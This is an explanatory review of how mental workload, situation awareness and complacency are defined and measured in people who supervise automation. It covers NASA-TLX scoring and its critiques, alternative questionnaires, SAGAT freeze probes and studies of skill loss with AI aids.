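# Mental workload, situation awareness and complacency in people who supervise automation, and how each is measured

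## The three areas and the model of automation they come from

Automation is a device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height, a control system keeps a chemical plant at its set temperature, and a program marks suspicious spots on a medical image. The person who used to do the work usually becomes a supervisor, who watches the automated system and must step in when it fails. Much of the literature calls this person an "operator". Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, have long studied such supervisors, first in aircraft and industrial plants and more recently in cars, hospitals and offices where people check the output of AI.

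Researchers look mainly for three problems in people who supervise automation. The supervisor's mental workload may be too high or too low. Situation awareness, the supervisor's grasp of what is going on, may be poor. The supervisor may also check a machine too little because it usually works, which researchers call complacency. Researchers can't measure any of these directly, so they infer them from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. All three appear in a model of automation from 2000, though the concern behind them predates it.

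### How automation makes a supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process control, is the classic account of that worry. It starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. They automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. Usually the operator has to monitor whether the automatic system is working properly and take over when it is not.

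Taking over from automation requires skills that operators no longer practise when they only supervise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring, the expert may have become a beginner again, and must take control when something is wrong with the plant and the work is harder than usual. The expert also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for its behaviour, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this.

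Monitoring automation is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms can do that part of the job, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Even a fully attentive operator would struggle to judge whether a computer is deciding correctly, because companies install computers to take more variables into account than a person can, and to do it faster.

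Much of Bainbridge's argument is reasoning, supported by a few experiments and some knowledge of real plants. At one plant, for example, the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. The paper remains useful as a list of things to look for. Its final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

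### Four classes of function, and how much of each

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a method for deciding which parts of a task to automate, and how far. They argued that designers have to consider these questions because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

The model divides any task into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Acquiring information means sensing and registering data, as a radar does when it detects an aircraft. Analysing it means working out what the data imply, such as where the aircraft will be in ten minutes. The four classes follow a rough account of how people handle information, in which they sense, interpret, decide and respond.

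Within each class, automation can range from fully manual to fully automatic. For choosing and acting, the 2000 paper uses a ten-step scale based on work that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At step 1 the computer gives no help. It lists the options at step 2, narrows them to a few at step 3, and suggests one at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From step 7 on it acts without consulting the person first. It always reports what it did at step 7, reports only on request at step 8, and reports only if its own rules call for it at step 9. At step 10 it acts and ignores the person.

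A system can have a high level of automation in one class and a low level in another. A weather radar, for example, gathers nearly all its data without help but makes no decisions. Researchers later combined class and level into a single quantity, the degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more and as it acts later in the task. They have tested whether failures do more damage when the degree of automation is higher.

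In the design procedure, the designer first chooses which classes of function to automate and a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then asks how these choices would affect the people who work with the system, which Parasuraman and colleagues made the primary test. If the effects are likely to be bad, the designer changes the level and asks again. Once a design passes, the designer applies the secondary tests, chiefly the reliability of the automation (the share of cases it handles correctly) and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. The designer may have to start again after these tests.

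Reliability can reasonably come second because even high reliability is not enough by itself. Bainbridge argues that supervisors are least prepared for failures when the machine almost never fails.

### The procedure at work: a conflict warning for air traffic controllers

For example, an aid can warn air traffic controllers of a conflict, which is when two aircraft are on course to pass closer together than the rules allow. Without the aid, controllers compare positions, heights and speeds on a radar screen and work out the future paths in their heads. With 20 aircraft in a sector, there are 190 possible pairs. Most are obviously not in conflict, but the controller still has to recognise that.

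Radar already acquires the information, so the aid mainly automates analysis. The designer might provisionally choose a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for decisions. The computer would then continuously project every aircraft's path and check every pair, and the controller would work out which aircraft should turn or climb.

The designer then considers how the aid would affect the controllers. Their workload should fall because they no longer have to compare pairs of aircraft, although looking into each warning takes some attention. Their situation awareness may improve if the display draws the predicted paths and helps them see what is coming, but it may decline if they only react to warnings and lose track of the overall traffic. If the aid hardly ever misses a conflict, controllers may stop scanning for conflicts themselves, and over the years they may get worse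 at spotting them. A trial with working controllers could show which of these effects occur, and the designer could respond with a different display, a lower level of automation or regular practice without the aid.

The next consideration is reliability. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 encounters between aircraft are real conflicts, and that the aid catches all 5 but also gives a false warning in 2 percent of the harmless encounters. That makes about 20 false warnings, so only one warning in five is real, even though the aid is right in 98 percent of all cases. Controllers who learn this may start responding slowly to warnings. The consequences of errors also differ by class of function. A false warning wastes a few seconds, whereas a computer that turned aircraft without a controller's approval could create a conflict. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues therefore recommended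 high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, provided the system proves reliable, but recommended that automation do no more than suggest an action when decisions are high-risk.

The procedure has no weights or thresholds, so it does not tell a designer how much loss of awareness is acceptable for a given reduction in workload. In *Designing automation for human use*, Parasuraman (2000) described the approach as qualitative and said that integrating it with quantitative models was an important need for future research.

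### Why three areas and not four

Under the 2000 model, designers should check four areas of human performance: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill degradation. Parasuraman's companion article lists the same four. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered critics who had dismissed such concepts as "folk models". Their defence focused on situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, rather than complacency or skill degradation.

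Workload, situation awareness and complacency belong together because a researcher can study all three while someone is supervising automation, often in a single session of an hour or two. Skill loss, by contrast, builds up over weeks or years and shows only when the person does the task by hand again, either because the automation has failed or because someone has removed it on purpose.

Researchers call the quality of that work return-to-manual performance, and it depends on more than skill. A pilot who flies badly in the first minute after an autopilot failure may have lost the skill of flying, or may not have known what the aircraft was doing. To isolate skill, a researcher has to test people before they get the automation and again after it is removed, warning them in advance both times.

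There have been two attempts at such a test in colonoscopy, where AI now marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4 percent afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a sign of lost skill but not proof, because the study is a single before-and-after comparison and something else may have changed in the meantime.

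Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI aid, while they had it, and after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9 percent of examinations before, 39.5 percent with the aid and 36.3 percent after. Some of the seven did far fewer examinations than others in the last phase, and the gap between the first and last phases almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent).

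For all 13 Norwegian doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp after the aid was removed were 0.95 times the odds before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.82 to 1.11. The fall in the Polish study works out to a ratio of about 0.73, which is outside that interval, though a smaller loss would fit the Norwegian figures. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also aimed for only about 100 examinations each with the aid, which may be too few to lose a skill, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer after it was removed. It is still unclear whether routine use of AI wears down this skill.

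### Workload, awareness and complacency defined

People have a limited capacity for taking in and responding to information. *Workload Assessment Methodology*, a 1986 handbook chapter by O'Donnell and Eggemeier, defines workload as the portion of that capacity which a task actually requires. Someone driving on an empty motorway can chat with a passenger. The same driver, looking for the right exit at a busy junction in heavy rain, stops talking mid-sentence because the driving now takes up the capacity that the conversation needs. The junction would require less capacity from a driver who knew the road, so workload depends on the person as well as the task.

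Automation does not always reduce mental workload. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Too little work is also a problem, and Bainbridge thought a supervisor with no real chance to take over had one of the worst kinds of job, very boring and very responsible.

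The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A driver who wants to change lanes, for example, sees a car in the mirror, realises that it is gaining, and foresees that it will be alongside in three seconds. The driver can fail at any of these steps, and failing to notice the car's speed can cause the same collision as failing to see the car.

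Awareness and workload are separate ideas, since a driver may be relaxed but unaware, or busy but fully aware, but they are hard to separate in practice. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched for hazards while supervising autonomous ground and air vehicles, and completed one questionnaire on awareness and another on workload. The relationship between the two scores was stable across vehicle types. Where awareness was worse, people had found the situation more demanding and understood it less, but had no less attention to give. However, a questionnaire that lowers the awareness score when demand is high will correlate with a workload questionnaire almost automatically, so the stable relationship is weaker evidence than it seems of a link between awareness and workload themselves.

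Complacency means monitoring automation less than some standard requires, so that the person supervising it misses its failures or notices them late. Suppose an office manager must check every Friday that the automatic backup has run. It always has, so the manager looks once every few months. The backup stops in March, and the manager finds out in June, when a disk fails and the files are gone.

The example has the three features of complacency that Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew from earlier definitions in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. A person has the task of monitoring an automated system. The person monitors it less often than some standard or optimum. This has a visible effect on how the whole system performs, usually because the person misses a failure or notices it late. If the manager had skipped the checks but the backup had kept working,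 there would have been no effect to observe. The standard is clear in the example, where checks are due every Friday, but for a pilot with thirty instruments someone has to work out how often each should be checked.

Trust and automation bias are easy to confuse with complacency. Trust is an attitude of expecting the automation to do its job. It may lead to complacency, but the manager could trust the backup completely and still check it every Friday because the rules require it, or distrust it and skip the check for lack of time. Automation bias means using an automated aid's advice in place of one's own search for information. A driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign shows automation bias. Complacency and automation bias overlap when a person fails to act because an aid gave no warning, and researchers have used both names for that case.

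Complacency also differs from the ordinary decline of attention over time. A lifeguard who watches a calm pool for an hour gets worse at noticing trouble, even though no automation is involved. A complacent supervisor may be wide awake from the first minute but busy with something else.

### Three kinds of measure

O'Donnell and Eggemeier sort workload measures into three groups, which also apply to measures of situation awareness and complacency. Self-report measures are people's own accounts of their state. Behavioural measures record what people do, including how well they do the task. Physiological measures record bodily responses, such as heartbeat, pupil size, brain activity or eye movements.

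| | Self-report | Behavioural | Physiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | Ratings of demand and effort | Errors; speed of response to an added task | Heart rate variability, pupil size, brain activity |
| Situation awareness | Ratings of one's own awareness | Answers to factual questions about the situation | Where the eyes go |
| Complacency | Questionnaires on attitudes to automation | Failures missed or noticed late; how often the person checks | How often the eyes visit the automated display |

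The questionnaires in the bottom row measure only complacency potential, the attitudes that may make someone prone to monitor too little. The measures in the other two columns assess whether the person actually does so.

A good measure responds to the thing it is meant to capture and to little else. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. Performance on the main task often does not change as load rises. O'Donnell and Eggemeier explain that people compensate by working harder, so over a wide range their results stay the same while their spare capacity shrinks. A pilot may fly equally well with two cockpit displays even though one leaves no spare capacity for an emergency. To measure spare capacity, experimenters add a second task, such as answering radio signals, and see how much performance on it suffers. The driver's conversation, which stops at the junction, is an informal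 second task of this kind.

Self-reports can also fail to measure what they are meant to. *Feedback and driver situation awareness (SA)* (2008) examined how the feedback drivers get from their cars affects their awareness. The effect showed when drivers talked aloud as they drove and when they answered questions from memory, but not when they rated their own awareness. The drivers seemed not to know what they were missing, which would make it hard for them to report.

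A measure should also leave the task undisturbed. An added task is a poor choice because it draws the supervisor away from the monitoring under study. Complacency is also difficult to measure by counting missed failures, because real failures are rare. Experimenters therefore stage them, but Bainbridge had already pointed out that people who often see a computer fail will stop trusting it. Adding more failures to get a firm number makes the machine less like the reliable one the study is about.

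Finally, a measure should predict something that matters, such as errors or accidents, and workload measures do this inconsistently. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, compared overall workload ratings with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks. Higher ratings clearly went with worse performance on only four of them. Workload measures also often disagree with each other. In one study, workload ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent. In some simulator experiments, heart rate variability rose with workload, although it is supposed to fall.

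Matthews and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. Researchers can stop asking what a score measures and keep it if it predicts errors, or they can accept that ratings describe how people see themselves at work, which is only loosely related to what their brains and bodies are doing. Under either approach, a workload rating and a heart recording from the same supervisor don't measure the same quantity, so their average has no clear meaning.

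## Measuring mental workload by questionnaire: the NASA Task Load Index

The simplest way to learn how demanding a task was is to ask the person who did it. Most researchers who do this use the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX. People rate a task on six scales after finishing it, and the researcher combines the ratings into one score from 0 to 100. The index comes from aviation research of the 1980s but is now used far beyond that field. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10 percent of all 2024 papers at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, relied on it.

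### From 19 factors to six scales

When researchers ask for a single rating of overall workload, people who have done the same task give very different answers, partly because they mean different things by "workload". One person thinks of time pressure, another of effort, and a third of how badly the task went. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, describe a three-year programme to reduce this problem. They defined workload as the "cost" to a person of reaching a certain level of performance. This definition is broader than the share of mental capacity a task takes up, because it can include physical effort and frustration.

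The index's developers started with 19 factors and asked people in many occupations whether each one was the same as workload, related to it or unrelated. More than 60 percent of them equated at least 14 of the factors with workload. Volunteers then rated those 14 after laboratory tasks and simulated flights. The results led to ten scales, one for overall workload and nine for its possible components: task difficulty, time pressure, own performance, mental effort, physical effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and type of activity, which ran from routine reactions to problem solving.

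The main data came from 16 experiments in which 247 people gave 3,461 ratings on each scale. Their tasks included mental arithmetic, following a moving target with a joystick, flying a simulator and supervising several semi-automatic systems at once. Hart and Staveland wanted no more than six scales, so that people could fill them in during real work. They looked for scales that responded to changes in difficulty, rose and fell with overall workload and added information the other scales lacked.

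Hart and Staveland dropped type of activity and fatigue because neither had much connection with overall workload. However, most of their experiments varied the order of the conditions to cancel out fatigue, so it had little chance to affect the ratings. That is a limitation for anyone studying supervisors on long shifts. They dropped stress because its ratings closely followed those for frustration (a correlation of 0.71) and because the word can mean almost anything. Task difficulty best predicted overall workload but did not show what made a task difficult, so they split it into mental and physical demand. They also merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they called arbitrary.

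The six remaining scales were mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In a validation study, six men did 13 tasks. Their ratings on the six scales together accounted for 78 to 90 percent of the variation in their overall workload ratings, depending on the type of task. In another study, people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83.

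These are good figures, but the first compares people's ratings with other ratings by the same people. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires, reports that the developers tested the index's validity but not its factor structure, which would show whether the six scales measure one thing or several.

### Calculating the score

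In the procedure from NASA's manual, the person completes the task and then marks a point on each of six lines, which are divided into 20 equal intervals. For mental demand, the person rates how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required. Five of the lines run from low to high, while performance runs from good to poor, so a mark further to the right always means more workload. The researcher converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100.

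The person then compares the six scales in all 15 possible pairs, each time picking the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale is picked, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The researcher multiplies each rating by its scale's weight, adds up the products and divides by 15, the sum of the weights. Hart and Staveland found that the ratings took less than a minute and the comparisons no more than two minutes. The same weights can be used for several versions of a similar task.

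Suppose that an operator has just spent an hour supervising an automated chemical process that developed a fault:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990 / 15 = 66.0. The plain average of the six ratings, called the Raw TLX, is 310 / 6 = 51.7. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the plain average but has no weight in the weighted score. The other five ratings average 60.

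There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites two surveys of published scores. Hertzum found an average of 42 across 556 papers, and Grier found scores from 6.21 to 88.5. The operator's 66 is well above Hertzum's average, but typical scores differ by field and type of task.

### Why many researchers drop the weights

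The plain average saves 15 comparisons and usually ranks tasks in much the same order as the weighted score. *Just Like This* (2026), an experiment on computer graphics, uses the plain average because it correlates closely with the weighted score and is now more common. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment on AI support for industrial decisions, also uses it, "following current recommendations". *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cautions that the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases, as they do for the chemical operator.

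It is also unclear how much the weights reduce differences between people who rate the same task, as they were meant to. With an earlier nine-scale version, Hart and Staveland found that weighted scores varied about 20 percent less between people than single ratings of overall workload did. The variation in a plain average of the scales fell between the two, so averaging alone produced some of the reduction. Nygren, whose 1991 analysis Babaei and colleagues cite, attributed all of it to averaging.

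The comparisons also restrict the possible weights. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, point out that anyone who answers consistently must end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as the chemical operator did. The top scale therefore gets a third of the total weight whether it mattered slightly more than the others or far more, and the bottom scale gets none even if it mattered almost as much as the rest. People who think two scales matter equally can give them equal weights only by contradicting themselves somewhere in the 15 choices.

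Virtanen and colleagues nevertheless think the plain average is justified only when all six scales matter about equally, which is rarely true of someone sitting at a screen. They suggest other ways to get weights, the simplest of which is called Swing. The person gives 100 points to the most important scale and 0 to 99 to each of the others, with ties allowed. If the operator gave mental demand 100, effort 90, temporal demand 80, performance and frustration 60 each, and physical demand 10, the score would be 61.5. The same six ratings have now produced scores of 51.7, 61.5 and 66.0, so a published score means little unless the researchers say how they calculated it. Of 75 CHI papers that Babaei and colleagues sampled, 14 reported using the plain average, two reported using the weights, and most of the others did not give enough detail to tell which method they used.

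### Fewer scales and different forms

Some researchers would also drop some of the scales. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions flown by 20 Finnish fighter pilots. The pilots had weighted the scales using the Swing method, and at least one gave mental demand 49 percent of the total weight, far more than the original method allows. Overall scores averaged 43.2 without weights and 47.0 with them.

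Physical demand averaged only 13.7, and leaving it out hardly changed the order of the missions. The average of the other five scales had a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean an identical order) with the full unweighted score. The average of just mental demand, temporal demand and frustration had a correlation of 0.83. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend the three-scale version when time is short.

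There is a good case for leaving out physical demand, at least for people who sit still, but the case for using only three scales is weaker. Both short versions are part of the full score they are compared with, so some correlation is guaranteed, and the analysis included no separate measure of workload. The paper's text also lists mental demand and effort as the highest-scoring scales, but its table gives frustration an average of 54.7 and effort only 41.1. If someone swapped the labels for frustration and effort, the three-scale version may contain the wrong scale.

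Dropping a scale also changes the score. Without physical demand, the pilots' average is about 49 instead of 43, although their workload was the same. Researchers therefore can't compare five-scale scores with the published six-scale ones.

The format of the questionnaire can also affect the ratings. Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, though the pattern across tasks stayed the same. Babaei and colleagues found 14 papers in their sample that had altered the scales, for example using seven points instead of the usual 21. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in scale design and how researchers round the ratings may bias results. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, found that response format and rounding both significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and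 that the format might also affect which experimental results are significant.

Taylor also confirmed that the reversed performance scale leads people to answer wrongly, a risk NASA had already mentioned in its instructions. Someone who did well should mark performance near 10, but may mark 90, thinking that higher means better, which adds about 13 points to the plain average.

### Two other questionnaires

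The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, or SWAT, has only three factors: time load, mental effort and psychological stress. Each can be low, medium or high, which makes 27 combinations. Before the experiment, each person sorts 27 cards, one for each combination, from the least workload to the most. A statistical method called conjoint analysis turns that order into a scale from 0 to 100. After a task, the person rates only the three factors, and the researcher looks up the score for that combination.

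In principle, SWAT has a better mathematical basis than the TLX, because equal distances on its scale are supposed to represent equal differences in workload. Its drawbacks are that the sorting task is long and the ratings are coarse, which is a problem because most tasks fall in the middle and people avoid extremes. Hart and Staveland describe an experiment in which people followed a moving target at different levels of difficulty. Difficulty clearly affected performance, but it explained only 9.0 percent of the variation in scores on NASA's earlier nine-scale questionnaire and 6.2 percent on SWAT, so they considered neither sensitive enough.

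The Cooper-Harper scale is older than the TLX and gives a single number. Test pilots use it to rate an aircraft's handling from one to ten, and researchers later adapted it to measure workload. Its great strength is that pilots train in a special aircraft whose handling can be changed, so they learn from experience what each number means. People filling in the TLX usually have no such reference. However, a single number cannot show whether the trouble was time pressure or frustration.

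The TLX is used far more than SWAT or the Cooper-Harper scale. In *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, De Winter (2014) found that use of the other two had grown only modestly. He attributed the TLX's dominance to a "Matthew effect", in which a method attracts more users because it is already popular, and found no sign that researchers were gradually improving the TLX.

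### High workload with little to do

A supervisor who watches a screen for hours and touches nothing may still report a high workload, because the TLX measures the burden on the person, and continually looking for something that almost never happens can be tiring. A monotonous watch can score high on mental demand, which includes looking and searching, and on frustration, which includes feeling irritated, stressed or annoyed.

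Suppose a night-shift supervisor gives ratings of 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 15 for temporal demand, 40 for performance, 75 for effort and 70 for frustration. The unweighted average is 45.8, close to Hertzum's average for all kinds of tasks. With weights of 4, 0, 1, 2, 5 and 3, in the same order, the score is 64.0, almost the same as for the operator who dealt with a fault. Dropping the weights can therefore understate the load of monitoring, because physical and temporal demand are low for anyone who sits and waits.

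*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) reviews experiments on sustained monitoring. People who watched for rare signals typically reported high workload on the TLX, and it rose further when the signals were harder to detect. Mental demand and frustration contributed most to the workload scores.

Inactivity alone does not have this effect. Grier found two groups in the literature who only had to wait, with no signal to watch for, and they scored only 12.0 and 14.8. By contrast, the highest average ratings in the 16 experiments that Hart and Staveland analysed came from a simulation in which people supervised automatic systems. The computer carried out the actions, but people had to choose them almost continuously and under time pressure.

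A high score can therefore come from overload or from monotony, and the remedies differ. An overloaded supervisor may need more automation, while a bored one may need more to do. The separate ratings help distinguish the two cases. Temporal demand, for example, was 60 for the operator with the fault and 15 for the night-shift supervisor.

### Whether the ratings can be averaged

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, argue that researchers should not combine the six ratings, because both the weighted score and the plain average are mathematically meaningless. Their objection concerns whether the ratings form an interval scale, where equal steps represent equal amounts (as with temperature in Celsius), or an ordinal scale, where only the order counts (as with finishing places in a race). They found that researchers can treat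 the TLX ratings as interval in most situations when studying groups, but only as ordinal when studying one person.

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningless if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose workload is the average of just two scales, mental demand and frustration. Task A scores 80 and 20, and task B scores 45 on both, so A has the higher workload, 50 against 45. But the amount of mental demand that one point represents is arbitrary. If a different form had compressed the mental demand scale so that 80 became 60 and 45 became 40, A would average 40 and B would average 42.5. B would then have the higher workload, although nobody's experience had changed. This can happen even with interval scales, because the two scales have no common unit.

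Hart and Staveland conceded in 1988 that their ratings might not be interval data. They relied on practical results, such as scores following changes in task difficulty. De Winter offers defenders of the index a more general answer, arguing that concepts such as workload do not reflect an empirical reality and that their purpose is to predict. Points in mathematics and French have no common unit either, but a student's grade average can still help predict how they will do at university.

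This answer works only if the score predicts something, and the mixed results Matthews and colleagues found leave that in doubt. Babaei and colleagues tested the plain average with 98 people who typed sentences using a single key. Groups of letters lit up in turn, for one second each in the easy version and half a second in the hard one, and people had to press the key at the right moment. People in the hard version needed about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), yet their average workload score was 48, against 52 in the easy version, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all participants, higher workload was only weakly correlated with slower typing (a rank correlation of −0.23).

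The typing experiment was a hard test for the index because each person tried only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Hart and Staveland had recommended giving people a reference task for this reason. The TLX is probably more useful when the same people rate several versions of a task. But a company that compares two control rooms with different staff has the same problem as the typing experiment, and it would learn little from a small difference between their average scores.

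In *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014) replied to de Winter that no questionnaire is enough by itself, and recommended measuring task performance and bodily signals as well. Bolton and colleagues recommend analysing the six ratings separately. Making six comparisons instead of one raises the risk of a chance finding, and doesn't show which system has the lower workload overall when one is less frustrating but more mentally demanding than the other. Researchers can also report the six ratings next to the overall score, as *Just Like This* does, which takes respondents no extra time.

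## Measuring situation awareness by interrupting the task: the SAGAT method

Workload is partly a matter of how work feels to the person doing it, so asking for a rating makes some sense. Situation awareness concerns facts outside the person. If an operator thinks a reactor is at 170 degrees when it is at 182, a researcher can discover the error by asking for the temperature, however sure the operator feels. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests operators this way in a simulator. The researcher stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was going on. Mica Endsley developed the technique in the 1980s, and researchers at first used it mostly in simulated fighter aircraft.

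### Three levels of awareness

Endsley calls the three parts of her definition (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing) Levels 1, 2 and 3. At Level 1, the operator has seen that the reactor is at 182 degrees and that the cooling valve is 60 percent open. At Level 2, the operator understands that the reaction is giving off more heat than the cooling removes. At Level 3, the operator foresees that the temperature will reach the shutdown limit in about four minutes. Each level builds on the one below, but an operator can see all the readings without understanding what they mean together.

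In this theory, awareness is a state of knowledge, separate from the work of acquiring it and from the decisions that follow. Good awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since an operator who foresees the shutdown may still open the wrong valve. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues mention researchers who instead use the term for the process of becoming aware, and others who doubt that it is more than a catch-all name for perception, memory and other familiar abilities.

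Charles Billings expressed a similar doubt in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995). He argued that nobody can measure an abstraction, and that explaining an error by poor awareness is circular. But he accepted that researchers can find out what an operator knows about the important parts of a situation, which is roughly what SAGAT does.

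### How a session works

The questions come from an analysis of the job. The researcher works out what operators are trying to achieve, which decisions this involves and what they need to know to make those decisions. For example, to keep a reactor from overheating, an operator must decide when to open the cooling valve. To decide that, the operator needs to know the temperature, whether the cooling is keeping up and how the temperature is likely to change.

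Covering a real job takes many questions. Collier and Follesø (also in Garland and Endsley) adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms and selected 35 readings. They asked how each had changed recently, how it compared with normal and how it would change in the next few minutes, which made 105 questions. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing the questions takes expert judgement, even though scoring the answers is objective. Two researchers could therefore study the same control room and get different results because they asked about different things.

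At each freeze, operators answer a random selection of questions from the list. If the researcher asked only about cooling, operators would soon watch the cooling more closely and seem more aware, when they had only shifted their attention from something else. The freezes also come at random times, because operators would notice if every freeze followed an alarm. Endsley advises against freezing in the first three to five minutes, when people are still building a picture of the situation, and suggests three to five practice freezes beforehand. Operators should guess when they are unsure, since people also rely on experience to fill gaps in real work. An unanswered question counts as wrong.

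The simulator records the true value of each reading at the moment of the freeze. For questions about meaning or the future, an expert who can see everything may have to supply the right answer. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a tolerance the researcher has set. If the reactor is at 182 degrees and the tolerance is 5 degrees, 185 is correct and 190 is wrong.

Suppose that 20 operators run a simulated reactor once by hand and once with an automatic controller. Each session has three freezes, and the researcher asks the same three questions every time, which gives 60 answers per question in each condition. The invented results might look like this:

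| Level | Question | Correct by hand | Correct with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the temperature? | 48 of 60 (80%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| 2 | Is the cooling removing more heat than the reaction produces, less, or the same? | 42 of 60 (70%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| 3 | In five minutes, will the temperature be in the normal, warning or shutdown range? | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The researcher compares the percentages one question at a time. If all the answers were independent, the 5-point drop at Level 1 would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The drops of 25 and 20 points would be about 2.9 and 2.2 standard errors, and would rarely occur by chance. Each operator gives several answers, so a proper analysis would also have to allow for differences between operators. With automation, these operators still read the display but no longer work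 out what the readings mean. An overall score, 70 percent by hand and 53 percent with automation, would hide this pattern, and Moens and colleagues advise against combining levels.

A low score can have causes other than the operator's inattention. Billings, following Richard Pew, distinguished the awareness a person has from the best that anyone could attain with the information available. If the display never showed how much heat the reaction was producing, even a perfect operator might get the Level 2 question wrong, and the remedy would be a better display. If the display did show it, the problem might be the layout or the operator's training.

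Counting correct answers can also mislead when little is changing. If most readings in a plant are steady, an operator who answers "no change" to everything will usually be right. Collier and Follesø therefore counted how often operators reported real changes and how often they reported changes that had not happened. From these they calculated an index on which 0.5 means no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

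As expected, licensed operators scored better than unlicensed staff, and scores fell after something went wrong in the plant. In an experiment, the researchers sometimes stopped a list of alarms from updating. Unexpectedly, the three most expert participants averaged 0.81 with the list stopped and 0.62 when it was updating. Collier and Follesø suggested that the live list, on top of a graphical alarm display, gave them too much to take in. With three people and several comparisons, the difference could also be due to chance.

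### When the expert system failed

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the classic experiment on automation and awareness. People who are "out of the loop" have stopped taking part in a task and struggle to take it over again. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach the kind of decision a human expert would make. The system then failed, and they had to decide for themselves. One factor studied was how much control participants kept over the decisions while the system was working.

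Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. This experimentally supported Bainbridge's worry about supervisors who suddenly have to take over. How much awareness people lost also depended heavily on how much control they had.

Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why automation might have this effect. People may lose skill, stop paying attention, become complacent, get different feedback from the system, or process information passively. They concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the options and think about where each one leads, while someone who watches a program choose can see the same information without doing either.

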